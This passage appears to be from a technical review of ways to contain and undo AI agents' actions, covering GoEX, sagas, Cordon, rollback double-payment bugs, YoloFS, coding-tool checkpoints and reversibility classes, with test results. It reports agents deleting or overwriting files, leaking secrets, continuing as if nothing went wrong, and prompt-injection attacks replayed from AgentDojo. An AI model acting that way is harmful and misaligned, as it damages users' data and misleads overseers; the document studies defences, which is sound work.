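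Even narrow credentials must give the agent enough access to do its job. An agent that answers questions from a customer database needs to read the database, so anyone who steals its token can read it too, although the service can limit how many records it returns.

Some jobs don't require the agent or the user's machine to hold a long-lived credential. Strumpflohner reports that the Nx team stopped using stored npm tokens after the attack. The registry now accepts releases through a verified link to the team's release system, and a person has to approve each one with a second factor. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which gets a token with reduced permissions for each session. Anthropic can revoke that token without cancelling the user's own, so there is less reason to hesitate over revoking it when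 an alert comes in.

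## GoEX and later systems for undoing actions in online services

Replacing a stolen key works because the cloud provider lets the owner cancel it. Many other actions in online services can also be undone. A program that can post a message or create a record can usually delete it. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly from UC Berkeley, describes a system for agents built around such reversals. The agent acts first, and the user then keeps the result or undoes it.

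They argue for this order because people often find it easier to judge an outcome than a proposed action. A user who can't tell whether a database command is right may see at once that the resulting customer list is wrong. Patil and colleagues compare this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe. They admit that judging by outcome doesn't suit every task, since someone who needs an audit report may care more about how the auditor reached the result. A good outcome can also hide a harmful side effect. A user who checks only an agent's useful report will keep it, unaware that the agent also sent the source data to a stranger.

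The GoEX paper also argues that isolation alone is not enough. A container works well when the agent's output can stay inside it. But a user who asks an agent to change their operating system's settings wants the change made on the real machine, and once the agent can do that, the container no longer protects those settings. Isolation also doesn't check whether the agent did what the user meant, and misunderstandings are common when requests are in ordinary language. These are reasons to add undo to isolation. GoEX itself runs model-written code in a container and gives that code only the credentials it needs.

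### How GoEx reverses an action

For web services, GoEx keeps a table that pairs each action with its reverse. If the table has no entry for an action, GoEx asks the language model to write one, then records whether the reversal worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model to be wrong at most once. That is reasonable for a chat message, but one failed reversal could do serious harm if the action deleted a customer's account. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it. A reverse action may need extra details, such as how many messages to delete when undoing a message sent on Slack, a workplace chat service.

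Most databases offer a more dependable method, the transaction, which groups changes so that they can be made permanent (committed) or cancelled together. GoEX can hold the transaction open until the user decides, which guarantees that the changes can be reversed but slows the database down and can make other users wait. It can instead commit at once and rely on the model to write a command that reverses the changes. GoEX tests that command on a small imitation of the database, also written by the model, so a mistake in the imitation could hide a mistake in the command.

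GoEx uses git to undo file changes and limits the agent to a folder inside a git repository. It can also prompt the model for a reverse command and test it on a copy of the folder. The git method fails if the agent also deletes the repository's history, as with the 48,218 lost files.

Saving the state before every action would take a lot of storage and computing time. Patil and colleagues therefore propose grouping related actions and saving the state once per group, so the user can reverse a group but not always a single action within it. They also propose an all-or-nothing option. If an agent has to update a customer's address in three places and the third update fails, the system reverses the first two so the customer doesn't end up with two addresses.

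### Deleted and sent emails

The running example in the GoEX paper is an assistant with access to the user's email. The user asks it to send an important message to their boss, but it sends a sensitive message to the wrong person.

If the assistant had deleted a message instead, GoEx could have saved a local copy first and restored the message from it. GoEx needs the local copy because it can't access the versions stored on the email provider's servers. The same method could work for the fourth test action, which deletes a record in an online service, if the agent's program can read the whole record first and the service accepts it back.

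Restoring a saved copy does not unsend a message. Some email services let the user cancel for a short time, but after that the recipient has it. For such actions, GoEx falls back on what Patil and colleagues call damage confinement, or limiting the worst the agent can do. The user can let the assistant read email but not send it. This prevents the harm rather than undoing it, but the user then has to send the message to the boss personally. How much access to withhold depends on the user's tolerance for risk. Patil and colleagues suggest that someone might accept a pizza delivered to the wrong address but not an agent with access to their bank.

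The version Patil and colleagues built is cruder. It looks for the name of a service in the user's request and supplies only that service's credential, so a request about Slack doesn't give the agent access to the bank. But if the user asks to email their boss, the system would supply the email credential, and the agent could still choose the wrong recipient. Patil and colleagues released the code but did not measure how often the system's reversals succeed.

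### Sagas

A task that involves several services needs a procedure for reversing its steps in the right order. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed one for databases in 1987, called a saga. A saga divides a long task into short transactions and pairs each with a compensating operation. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) adapts sagas to agents. The program that runs the agent waits for each call to a service to finish before making the next. If it has to abandon the task, it compensates the completed calls in reverse order.

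Suppose an agent books a hotel and then a train for a conference, but then finds that the conference is full. The program cancels the train and then the hotel. The railway may keep a €10 fee, and both companies still have the user's details. The cancellation can also fail, for example if the railway's website is down, leaving the user with a train ticket they no longer need. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that compensation is a separate operation that needs its own permissions and can go wrong in its own ways.

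Somebody also has to choose the compensating operation. *SagaLLM* (2025) describes a system that saves each step's inputs, outputs and reasoning, then uses them to work out what to reverse, whether for a single operation or a whole task. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) argues that because SagaLLM relies on the language model to find the compensating operation and its inputs, the model can make things up during recovery too. This objection is serious, since Lemkin's agent was also wrong about recovery. Compensating operations written and tested by a developer are safer, but somebody has to write one for every action the agent may take.

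### Holding messages back until the end

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that delays an agent's actions, whereas compensation begins after the harm has happened. Cordon sits between the agent and its tools. File changes go to a shadow copy of the workspace, while messages and other external actions wait in an outbox. Cordon checks the whole task before anything takes effect. If the task passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards both. The user or a set of rules can therefore judge a finished result, as Patil and colleagues wanted, before any email is sent.

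Checking the whole task can also reveal problems that no single step shows. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads log files that contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a Slack message to colleagues. Each step is normal, but the message may contain the secret. Cordon records which earlier results each result came from, so it can block the message even if the key no longer appears word for word. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) makes a related criticism of existing access-control software. Such software judges each request separately, which makes it hard to stop an agent from sending data out after it has read something confidential.

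Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks, which combined five kinds of risk with nine kinds of existing defence. With no defence, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Their imitations of the existing defences, which included sandbox policies and output filters, stopped 14, missed 26, and detected 5 only after the harm. Cordon stopped all 45. In one case, a clean-up command deleted many files in a folder the agent was allowed to write to. A sandbox would have permitted this, but the number of deletions exceeded Cordon's threshold. A similar threshold might have caught the script that deleted 55,550 files, if those files had been in the shadow copy.

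Chen and colleagues designed both the tasks and the rules, so the perfect score may not hold for other kinds of risk or against an attacker who knows the rules. They also tested whether Cordon interfered with harmless work. On a selection of tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the agent scored 87.5% without Cordon and 90% with it, a difference within normal variation. On a selection from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it scored 100% either way, so those tasks were probably too easy to reveal a small loss.

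The average risky task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds when Cordon asked for approval and got it. When every risky action was rejected, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because many tasks ended early. In all 15 trials of a separate rollback test, Cordon restored the workspace well enough for the agent to continue, and the median rollback took about 4 milliseconds. Git's ordinary restore command failed all 15, mainly because it left behind files that Git wasn't tracking.

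Cordon's guarantees cover only actions that pass through it. It either blocks tools it can't monitor or records that they crossed its boundary. Once it has released a message, it can only help with compensation. Delay also suits some actions better than others. A Slack message can wait until the end of a task, but an agent that needs a booking number to continue has to make the booking first.

### Paying twice after a rollback

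Rollback can cause new harm when an agent has already taken actions that restoring a snapshot can't undo. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with LangGraph, a framework for building agents. A user approves an invoice, and LangGraph saves a snapshot. In the next step, the agent pays the invoice and then requests a receipt from a service that an attacker controls, which returns an error. LangGraph saves a new snapshot only after a step finishes, so recovery returns the agent to the earlier snapshot, in which the invoice is approved but unpaid, and the agent pays it again.

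LangGraph correctly restored an unaltered snapshot. The problem arises because rollback combines the agent's old state with the current state of the outside world. A badly timed crash could have the same effect without any attacker. The agent can also lose track of something it still needs to manage. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent creates a cloud credential, crashes before recording it, and creates another after the rollback. The original credential still works, but the agent has no record of it, so it won't revoke it.

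To see how common such problems are, they ran 347 tasks from two sets of agent tests in each of five frameworks, for 1,735 runs in total, and restored each run to a randomly chosen snapshot. In 40 runs (2.3%), an external effect remained that the restored agent had no record of. That figure probably understates the risk for agents that make payments or send messages, because few of the test tasks had lasting effects on outside services. One of the frameworks, E2B, saves a sandbox's entire file system and memory, but that snapshot can't include the state of an outside payment service.

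Whether the agent records a payment before or after making it, a failure can still occur between the two steps. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 tasks that involved payments, messages or changes to online resources, and caused a failure between the action and the record. Recovery went wrong in 90 tasks when the agent acted first, because it could repeat an action it had already taken, and in 93 when it recorded first, because it could skip an action it had never taken. These rates apply only when a failure occurs between the two steps, which would normally be rare.

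An idempotency key, which is an identifier that the agent's program attaches to a request, can prevent a duplicate payment. The service stores the key with the payment, and if another request arrives with the same key, it returns the original result instead of paying again. The program also needs to store the key outside the snapshot so that a rollback can't erase it. The table follows an invented €500 payment with the key "A17".

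| Point in the task | Agent's state | Record outside the snapshot | Total paid with no key or record | Total paid with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User approves, program saves snapshot | approved, unpaid | empty | €0 | €0 |
| Program prepares to pay | approved, unpaid | A17 started | €0 | €0 |
| Service pays | paid | A17 started | €500 | €500 |
| Rollback | approved, unpaid | A17 started | €500 | €500 |
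| Agent tries again | paid | A17 finished | €1,000 | €500 |

After the rollback, "A17 started" doesn't show whether the payment went through. With the key, the program can safely send the request again. If the service has already paid, it returns the earlier result, and if it hasn't, it pays now. Without a key that the service recognises, the program would have to check with the service or a person to find out what happened. Cordon resends a released action only if it has evidence that the earlier attempt didn't complete.

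The key has to be the same on both attempts. If the program generates a random key after the snapshot and stores it only in the agent's state, the rollback erases it, and the next attempt uses a new key and pays a second time. The language model shouldn't choose the key either, because it might choose a different one on the second attempt. In about two-thirds of Wu and colleagues' runs, the agent did something materially different when it repeated its work from the same snapshot. It is better to derive the key from the user's approval, so that both attempts share a key and next month's €500 invoice, which has its own approval, gets a different one.

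Wu and colleagues recommend idempotency guarantees and durable records but did not test them with agents. The underlying method is older. According to *Agent libOS* (2026), a paper on a runtime system for agents, a system called RIFL prevents duplicate requests with stable identifiers and lasting records of completed work. However, *Evidence-Guided Recovery* notes that saving a request locally isn't enough if the service doesn't check for duplicates.

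### What services would have to offer

Even a service that checks for duplicates may give an agent no good way to reverse a single mistaken payment. In *Tracking State Footprints*, released in October 2026 ahead of its journal volume, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) argue that services should be redesigned with agents in mind. They want writes to be tentative by default, so that a booking or payment takes effect only when the agent's program confirms it. Where that isn't possible, they want the service to offer a compensating operation. They also want each request to carry an identifier for its task, so that a service can reverse everything the task did, including in other services it called.

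For the trip to the conference, the hotel and the railway would each hold a place while the agent checked whether the conference had room. If the conference was full, the agent's program would cancel the task, and both companies would release the places with no fee. The holds would still cost the companies money because they couldn't sell those places in the meantime. Mraz and colleagues leave open how long a service should keep a tentative write for an agent that works for hours. Expiry dates would limit the cost but might cancel legitimate tasks.

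Their experiment used four coding tasks to examine what goes wrong when several agents work in parallel, and did not test tentative writes. On a task that changed shared code, running the agents in parallel took about 40% less time than running them in sequence, but the result was wrong because some agents relied on code that others had changed or removed. A plan that accounted for these dependencies succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as running the agents in sequence. This supports their view that a program should track what each agent reads and writes. Reversing one task without damaging another would also require this tracking. The experiment doesn't show that payment companies or hotels would accept the change.

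Research on agents has paid little attention to reversal. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found that only 27, about 6%, offered any rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had become corrupted, or what resources it took. Ding and colleagues call their counts estimates, not a census, and most of the works are research papers, so the share among commercial products could be different. But they searched specifically for work on rollback and related topics, which should have raised the count. Companies already need this ability, since 79% of respondents to a 2026 survey of businesses cited by Wu and colleagues had reversed something an agent did.

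## YoloFS and other file systems that can reverse an agent's changes

Changes to files are easier to undo than payments or messages, because every change to a file on the user's machine passes through the operating system, which can keep the old version. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a Linux file system that keeps the old version of any file an agent's commands change or delete. The name comes from "YOLO mode", programmers' slang for letting an agent run without asking permission.

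### How agents damage files

Zhong and colleagues first collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports covered 13 coding tools, and most were complaints on GitHub. In 207 of them, somebody had suffered harm or demonstrated an attack. Overwriting was the most common harm (44%), followed by deletion (39%) and leaked secrets (17%). In 42% of the cases, the harm reached outside the project folder.

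Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 31% of cases were easy to repair, for example with a git command, and 29% took a lot of work. In the other 40%, at least some of the loss was permanent. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

These percentages describe what people report, which may differ from what happens. A user will probably complain about losing a home directory but may never find out that an agent silently leaked a key. Of the reports that covered whether victims knew about the harm, only 8% involved victims who didn't, and those came from security researchers. The true share of leaks is therefore probably higher than 17%.

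The coding tools' own protections failed in 147 of the 290 reports. In 77, the agent used the shell to do something that the tool's rules restricted only in its built-in editor. Another 41 involved sandboxes that blocked legitimate work or left accessible files unprotected, and some users turned their sandbox off because of repeated requests to step outside it. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the file system is a better place for both limits and undo, because a deletion looks the same there no matter how the agent writes the command.

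### How YoloFS holds changes back

An agent's commands run with YoloFS as their entire file system, layered over the real one. The commands can read and change the user's files as usual, but the changes go to a separate store. When a command opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file to the store and the command writes to the copy. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS marks the path as empty and leaves the original alone. A table in memory records whether each changed path leads to a stored copy, to an original elsewhere on the disk, or to nothing. Renaming a 50 GB folder therefore changes the table and copies no data.

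YoloFS also appends each change to a journal. At the end of the session, a companion program replays the journal and lists the files that the agent added, modified, renamed or deleted. The user can then commit the changes to the real disk, abort the session, or decide later. The agent can't commit or abort because the kernel checks which file system the requesting process runs on and refuses requests from the agent's side. The agent's commands also can't bypass YoloFS to reach the original files, whereas they could delete an ordinary git history.

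After every command, YoloFS adds a marker to the journal, which serves as a snapshot. The changes between two markers belong to one command, so the agent gets a list of what that command changed, even if all it typed was "make package". If a later command writes to the same file, YoloFS starts a new copy and keeps the previous one. To undo a command, the agent "travels" to an earlier marker. The companion program rebuilds the table for that marker, and the kernel switches to it. The journal keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can return to them if the rollback was a mistake, and the user can see what the agent reversed. ZFS, an older file system with snapshots, discards any changes made after a snapshot when it rolls back to it.

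Undo can't reverse an agent's reading of a secret, so YoloFS also controls access to files. Depending on the rule for a path, YoloFS allows all access, allows only reads, denies all access, asks the user about every access, or asks only about writes. A folder's rule covers everything in it unless a more specific rule applies. For example, a user could have YoloFS ask about the home directory, allow the project folder inside it, and deny the project's .env file.

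Suppose the agent builds a project that contains a malicious package, whose script tries to read the user's SSH key. YoloFS pauses the script and asks the user whether to allow access to that file. If the user refuses or doesn't answer in time, the read fails. The user can save the answer as a rule, which applies to every command and takes effect without restarting the agent. If the script has also altered the shell's startup file, that change appears in the list of changes after the build, so the agent can return to an earlier state and try another package.

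YoloFS covers only the processes that run on it. If the agent deletes a table through a database server that the user started earlier, the server writes to the real disk. YoloFS doesn't limit network connections either, and Zhong and colleagues leave those to other tools.

### What the tests of YoloFS found

To see whether agents would use the undo, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a packaging command deleted the source code, and a formatting command deleted documentation. Three tasks used compiled programs, so the agent couldn't read the script beforehand. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted the tasks with and without YoloFS, and nobody told it to look for damage.

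Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8. After the packaging command, it saw that the source folder, README and licence were gone, returned the files to an earlier state, and traced the cause through the scripts. In the other three tasks, it accepted the damage as part of the job. One of these involved a deployment script that copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. The changes were still waiting for review, so a user could have rejected them.

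The other tools did little better than Claude Code alone. Copilot CLI, GitHub's terminal agent, let the damage happen in 10 tasks. Google's Gemini CLI did so in 9 and failed to run the command in the other 2. Codex asked each time to run the command outside its sandbox, but didn't mention the hidden damage.

The damage stayed reversible in these tests, but no real users took part, so the results don't show whether users would catch what the agent missed. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code each, which made a missing file easy to notice. A build in a large project can change thousands of files, and few people would read a list of them line by line.

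Another 112 tasks tested ordinary work. Each involved one operation, such as copying or deleting a file, performed inside the project, outside it, or through a symbolic link. A program simulated the user and chose "allow" and "don't ask again" whenever it could.

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Average questions to the user per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
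| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of questions that Claude Code asked, though Codex asked just as few. The questions are also easier to answer because they name a file and an operation. The stand-in user always said yes, so the test can't show whether people would give better answers.

YoloFS was nearly as fast as Ext4, a standard Linux file system. Times for reading and writing a large file were within about 2% of Ext4's. Zhong and colleagues also replayed a series of changes to the Linux kernel's source code, rebuilding the kernel after each one. YoloFS matched Ext4 until the final commit of more than 100,000 files, which added 3.5 seconds. OverlayFS, the overlay system built into Linux, was 18% slower than YoloFS in this test, and in a separate test it could not handle more than about 50 snapshots.

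Storage could be a bigger problem. If an agent changes a 20 GB data file in ten successive commands, YoloFS may have to keep ten versions, or 200 GB, until the user commits or aborts.

### Copying the project before each command

A simpler system can copy the agent's whole workspace before a command and restore the copy if something goes wrong. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes one that sorts each command by its text. It runs harmless commands, such as those that list files, without making a copy, and blocks commands on a list of destructive ones. For any other command, such as one that installs a package, it copies the workspace, runs the command, and checks the exit code, the number with which a program reports success or failure. If the code indicates failure, the system restores the copy. Otherwise, it deletes the copy.

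This protects well against an installation that breaks halfway, but not against a harmful command that succeeds. If a packaging script deletes the source folder and then finishes normally, the exit code indicates success and the system discards the only remaining copy. YoloFS would keep the folder until the user had reviewed the deletion. The list of blocked commands is also weak because an unlisted command can have the same effect as a listed one. Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in commercial tools.

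Yan tested the system on a 250 MB Python project with ten scenarios, half of them involving errors or destructive commands. All 80 attempts, 20 in each of four categories, had the intended result, including 20 rollbacks after failed commands. Even if the attempts were independent, 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14% at the 95% confidence level, and repeating a few scenarios provides weaker evidence than independent attempts would. The agent's model had only about 26 million parameters, far fewer than the models in commercial coding agents, so its commands are a poor guide to what a capable agent would try. The test is good evidence only that the copying and restoring code works.

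Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per operation. The percentage doesn't match the timings, because installing a package took 4.69 seconds directly and 6.51 seconds in the sandbox, which is 39% longer. The figure in seconds is more useful because most of the delay comes from copying the project. At the same speed, copying a 10 GB project would add about 73 seconds to every command that required a copy. Yan suggests that the snapshots built into ZFS could be faster, but the prototype didn't use them.

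### Solitude

Systems that let an untrusted program work on a disposable version of the user's files existed before language models. Liang, Venkatakrishnan and Sekar described one that sent the program's changes to a hidden store and gave the user a summary when the program finished. In 2008, *Application-Level Isolation and Recovery with Solitude*, by Jain, Shafique and colleagues, extended the idea to programs such as web browsers and file-sharing software. Each isolated environment in Solitude is a copy-on-write overlay, in which a program can read the original files but its changes go to a separate layer. The user can discard the whole layer or commit selected files. The sandboxing tool jai offers a similar overlay for agents.

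Solitude also helps after a mistaken commit, when YoloFS can no longer undo the changes. If a user moves an infected photo program to the real disk, Solitude marks its files as tainted and records which other programs use them and what those programs then change. It can later reverse those changes while keeping the user's unrelated work. This matters because people who approve too many prompts may also commit without looking closely.

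By default, however, a program in Solitude can read the user's files, though the user can deny access to sensitive ones. Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to protect integrity and said that confidentiality was not a fundamental objective. YoloFS partly fills that gap by prompting the user about individual files. It also separates the effects of each command, so the user can undo one bad deletion without losing an hour of good work.

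### Checkpoints in coding tools

The undo built into a coding tool usually covers less than YoloFS because it works from inside the tool. Claude Code, for example, takes a checkpoint before each user prompt, and Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* lists Write, Edit and NotebookEdit as the tools it tracks. As of September 2026, Claude Code's /rewind command doesn't cover shell commands, according to Anthropic's documentation.

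Rewinding also doesn't restore most edits by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts, and it skips symbolic and hard links. Claude Code keeps snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the last checkpoint. Anthropic recommends using version control as well.

Codex used to have its own undo. Its change note, jif-oai's *feat: git tooling for undo*, describes a "ghost commit", a hidden git snapshot of the project that didn't appear in the user's history. According to *Commit Graph* (2026), a copy of the project's change log, a developer removed these snapshots in April 2026 and made the undo command report that the feature was unavailable. In May, OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* listed no undo or rewind command. It listed one command that shows what has changed and another that copies the conversation,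 but neither restores files. In August, a user was still asking for the undo command to return, in the OpenAI forum thread */undo and Conversation Pollution in Codex*.

The Codex desktop app has buttons for reverting all changes, one file, or one block of lines, according to OpenAI's *Review*. The feature requires a git repository and shows every uncommitted change, whoever made it. It can therefore show a deletion made by a shell command, but a user who reverts everything may also lose their own edits. *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI* (2026) advises people who use Codex in the terminal to commit before and after each session, which makes the agent's changes easier to separate from the user's.

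Copilot CLI comes closer to a general undo. According to GitHub, it uses git to take a snapshot of the workspace at every prompt and has an undo command. Undo needs a git repository with at least one commit, and git can't restore a home directory outside that repository.

### An edit, a deletion and an upload

Suppose a user has committed a project to git and asks an agent to update its prices. The agent changes prices.py with its editing tool. It then runs a cleanup script that deletes notes.md, and later runs a command that uploads customers.csv to an outside server. None of these steps produces an error. The table shows what each system could restore afterwards. YoloFS's integration with Claude Code wraps the agent's commands, so the YoloFS row assumes that the editing tool's changes also pass through YoloFS.

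| System | prices.py | notes.md | customers.csv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code checkpoints | old version saved and restorable | deletion not recorded, no copy | upload not recorded |
| Codex app with git | restorable to the last commit | restorable to the last commit | upload not recorded |
| Yan's sandbox | copy discarded after the command succeeds | copy discarded after the command succeeds | upload not reversible |
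| YoloFS | old version kept until the user commits | original kept until the user commits | upload not recorded or reversible |

With YoloFS, the agent or user could go back to the marker between the edit and the deletion, restoring the notes and keeping the new prices. Git could also restore the notes alone, but would lose any paragraph the user had added to them since the last commit.

No system in the table can retrieve the uploaded customer data. YoloFS's journal doesn't show that the agent read the file, because reads in the project folder are allowed and the journal records only reads that YoloFS blocks or asks the user about. The coding tool's session log would probably contain the upload command, but if that command ran a script, the log might not show what the script sent.

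### The four test actions

YoloFS handles deletions outside the project well. By default, it prompts the user before a command touches the home directory. If the user approves, the original files stay on the disk until the user commits. With YoloFS, Guillemot could have aborted the session and kept his home directory. Claude Code's checkpoints would not have covered that deletion, a git repository covers only its own folder, and Yan's sandbox copies only the workspace.

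YoloFS can also stop an agent from reading a credential file. If the agent tries to read an SSH key in the home directory, YoloFS prompts the user and blocks the read if the user refuses. It doesn't prompt the user about a .env file in the project unless the user has added a rule for it.

YoloFS does not stop an agent from sending any data it can read to an unknown host. Denying access to a file would protect it, but the agent usually needs to read most of the project, so protecting the files it can read requires limiting network connections.

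If the agent uses the user's credential to delete a record in an online service, aborting the YoloFS session does not restore the record. Denying the agent access to the stored credential would prevent the deletion, but this is practical only if the agent can do its work without that credential.

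## Reversibility Classes: sorting actions by whether they can be undone

YoloFS can keep the original of every file because it controls the file system. Nobody controls all the online services an agent might use, so it would help to know before each action whether anyone could reverse it. The agent could then make reversible changes freely and ask a person about the others. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint dated November, proposes five "Reversibility Classes" for this purpose and tests parts of the scheme.

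### The five classes

An action's class depends on what the action does when it succeeds and what the agent could do about it afterwards with the access it already has. The examples below are tools that Waghmare and Sufi tested.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | changes nothing outside the agent | list the changes that git will include in the next commit | act alone |
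| R1, restorable | the agent can restore the earlier state exactly | make a git commit | act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | a known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | create a database table | ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | clear git's selection of changes for the next commit | ask every time |
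| R4, irreversible | nobody can recall or offset the effect | run a command that can overwrite any row in a database | never act without explicit permission |

R3 also includes changes to passwords and access rights. A message to outsiders belongs in R4 even if the sender can delete it, because the recipients may already have read it.

An earlier paper, *Revisable by Design* (2026), sorted actions into four groups: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that can only be compensated, and those with no remedy. It argues that a better model or prompt can't make mistakes in the last two groups less harmful, and that only a change to the tools can, such as a service adding a cancellation command. Waghmare and Sufi's R3 adds a case that matters in practice, where recovery is possible but the agent can't do it alone.

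The classes don't measure how serious an action is. A refund may offset a mistaken payment, but the customer could miss a rent payment while waiting for it. Reading a credential file would count as R0 on its own, although it may be the first step of a theft.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

An action counts as R1 only if somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

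Suppose an agent that manages an online shop mistakenly lowers a camera's price from €500 to €50. The shop's log records both prices, which meets the first condition. But the log doesn't let the agent raise the price again, which only a manager can do, and it doesn't undo the sale to a customer who has already bought the camera for €50.

A program can meet the first condition by saving a copy before the agent acts. Under the scheme, the system's owner may then lower the action to R1, but only if the program confirms the copy before the action starts. If the copy fails, the action keeps its original class. A copy can't lower the class of a disclosure.

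The third condition is harder to apply. If an agent edits a shared document and the service automatically emails everyone who follows it, outsiders have learned of the change. Waghmare and Sufi classify this edit by whether the agent can restore the document, and ignore the incidental email. They acknowledge that another reviewer might reasonably choose a higher class.

### The register and the gate

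Waghmare and Sufi compiled a register of 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the tools that can change anything are in R4.

Agents use the irreversible tools much less often than these numbers might suggest. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls and found that only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude made those ratings, and almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where most work is reading and editing files.

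When an agent tries to use a tool, a classifier looks it up in the register. The tool's default class is based on the worst thing the tool can do, and rules can lower the class for particular uses, such as a file edit that only requests a preview. The rules have to be narrow. For example, a database command that starts with SELECT normally reads data, but it can call a function that changes data, so the first word is not enough to make it R0. A gate refers anything in R2, R3 or R4 to a person and leaves R0 and R1 to the agent program's existing permission settings. An unknown tool normally counts as R4.

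MCP servers can already label their own tools as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi compared these labels with a separate register for 481 tools and found different classes for 118. Using the labels instead of the register would have removed the gate's confirmation prompt for 20 tools and added one for 41. The labels also can't express compensation. But the comparison can't show which classes were right, because the register's own ratings are drafts written with AI help.

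The only human check gives some reason to doubt those drafts. Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148 of them, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. His ratings matched the register for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for 6. The AI's proposals contained mistakes too, such as recommending R0 for a browser search tool because it had missed an option that saves the results to a file.

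The disagreement was greatest in R1, where it also matters most. Sufi reviewed all 31 tools in that class and agreed with the register on one. He moved the other 30 to classes in which the gate would prompt a person. He agreed on 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4. The register's ratings of harmless and irreversible tools therefore seem fairly consistent, but whether an agent can exactly restore what the R1 tools change needs separate testing. Even the agreement is weak evidence, because people on the same project produced both sets of ratings with AI help.

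### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi applied the gate to recorded agent runs to estimate what it would catch. They took 1,046 runs from AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection against agents that use tools such as email and banking, and 1,112 from τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation. The test included a planted instruction in 949 runs, and the other 1,209 were benign. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of these successes to a particular action.

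Once an agent had read any data during a session, the gate in this test also classed as R4 every action that could send data out, unless the destination was on an allowlist. The allowlist was empty in the replay. This rule deals with the stolen credential, since reading the key is R0 but a later upload is R4.

| Rule for asking a person | Attack actions flagged, out of 29 | Approval requests in benign runs |
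|---|---|---|
| Ask about severe actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session-aware gate | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session-aware gate, with web pages treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The session-aware gate flagged 11 more attack actions than the simple read/write rule and made only nine more requests in the benign runs. All 11 were in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, and the gate flagged them because it treated fetching a web page as possible disclosure. When it treated fetching as ordinary reading, it flagged the same number of attack actions as the read/write rule. Fetching a page can disclose data because the request goes to somebody's server and the address can contain data, such as a password added to the end.

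The five classes by themselves therefore caught no more attacks than a read/write rule. Waghmare and Sufi did not test a read/write rule combined with the same check on web requests, which might also have caught the 11.

Both rules would also interrupt people so often that they might stop reading the prompts carefully. Agents completed the task in 770 of the benign runs, and the session-aware gate would have let only 119 of those finish without an interruption.

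All the runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, and current models may attempt different actions. A replay also can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal, or whether a user would have refused at all. Waghmare and Sufi did not measure reduction in harm, so 29 out of 29 is not a prevention rate.

### Restoring a file can erase a colleague's work

Restoring a single file can erase newer work, just as restoring a whole Replit database can. Suppose an agent wrongly edits the first paragraph of a report, and a colleague then corrects the second. Restoring the snapshot from before the agent's edit brings back the original first paragraph but deletes the colleague's correction.

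Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four small text files and three recovery methods. The simplest restored the whole snapshot. A more cautious one restored it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third was a three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current file to separate the agent's changes from the colleague's. If the changes don't overlap, the merge reverses the agent's and keeps the colleague's.

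| Colleague's later edit | Restore whole snapshot | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | original restored | original restored | original restored |
| Different paragraph | colleague's edit lost | no change, left for a person | agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| Same line | colleague's edit lost | no change, left for a person | no change, left for a person |

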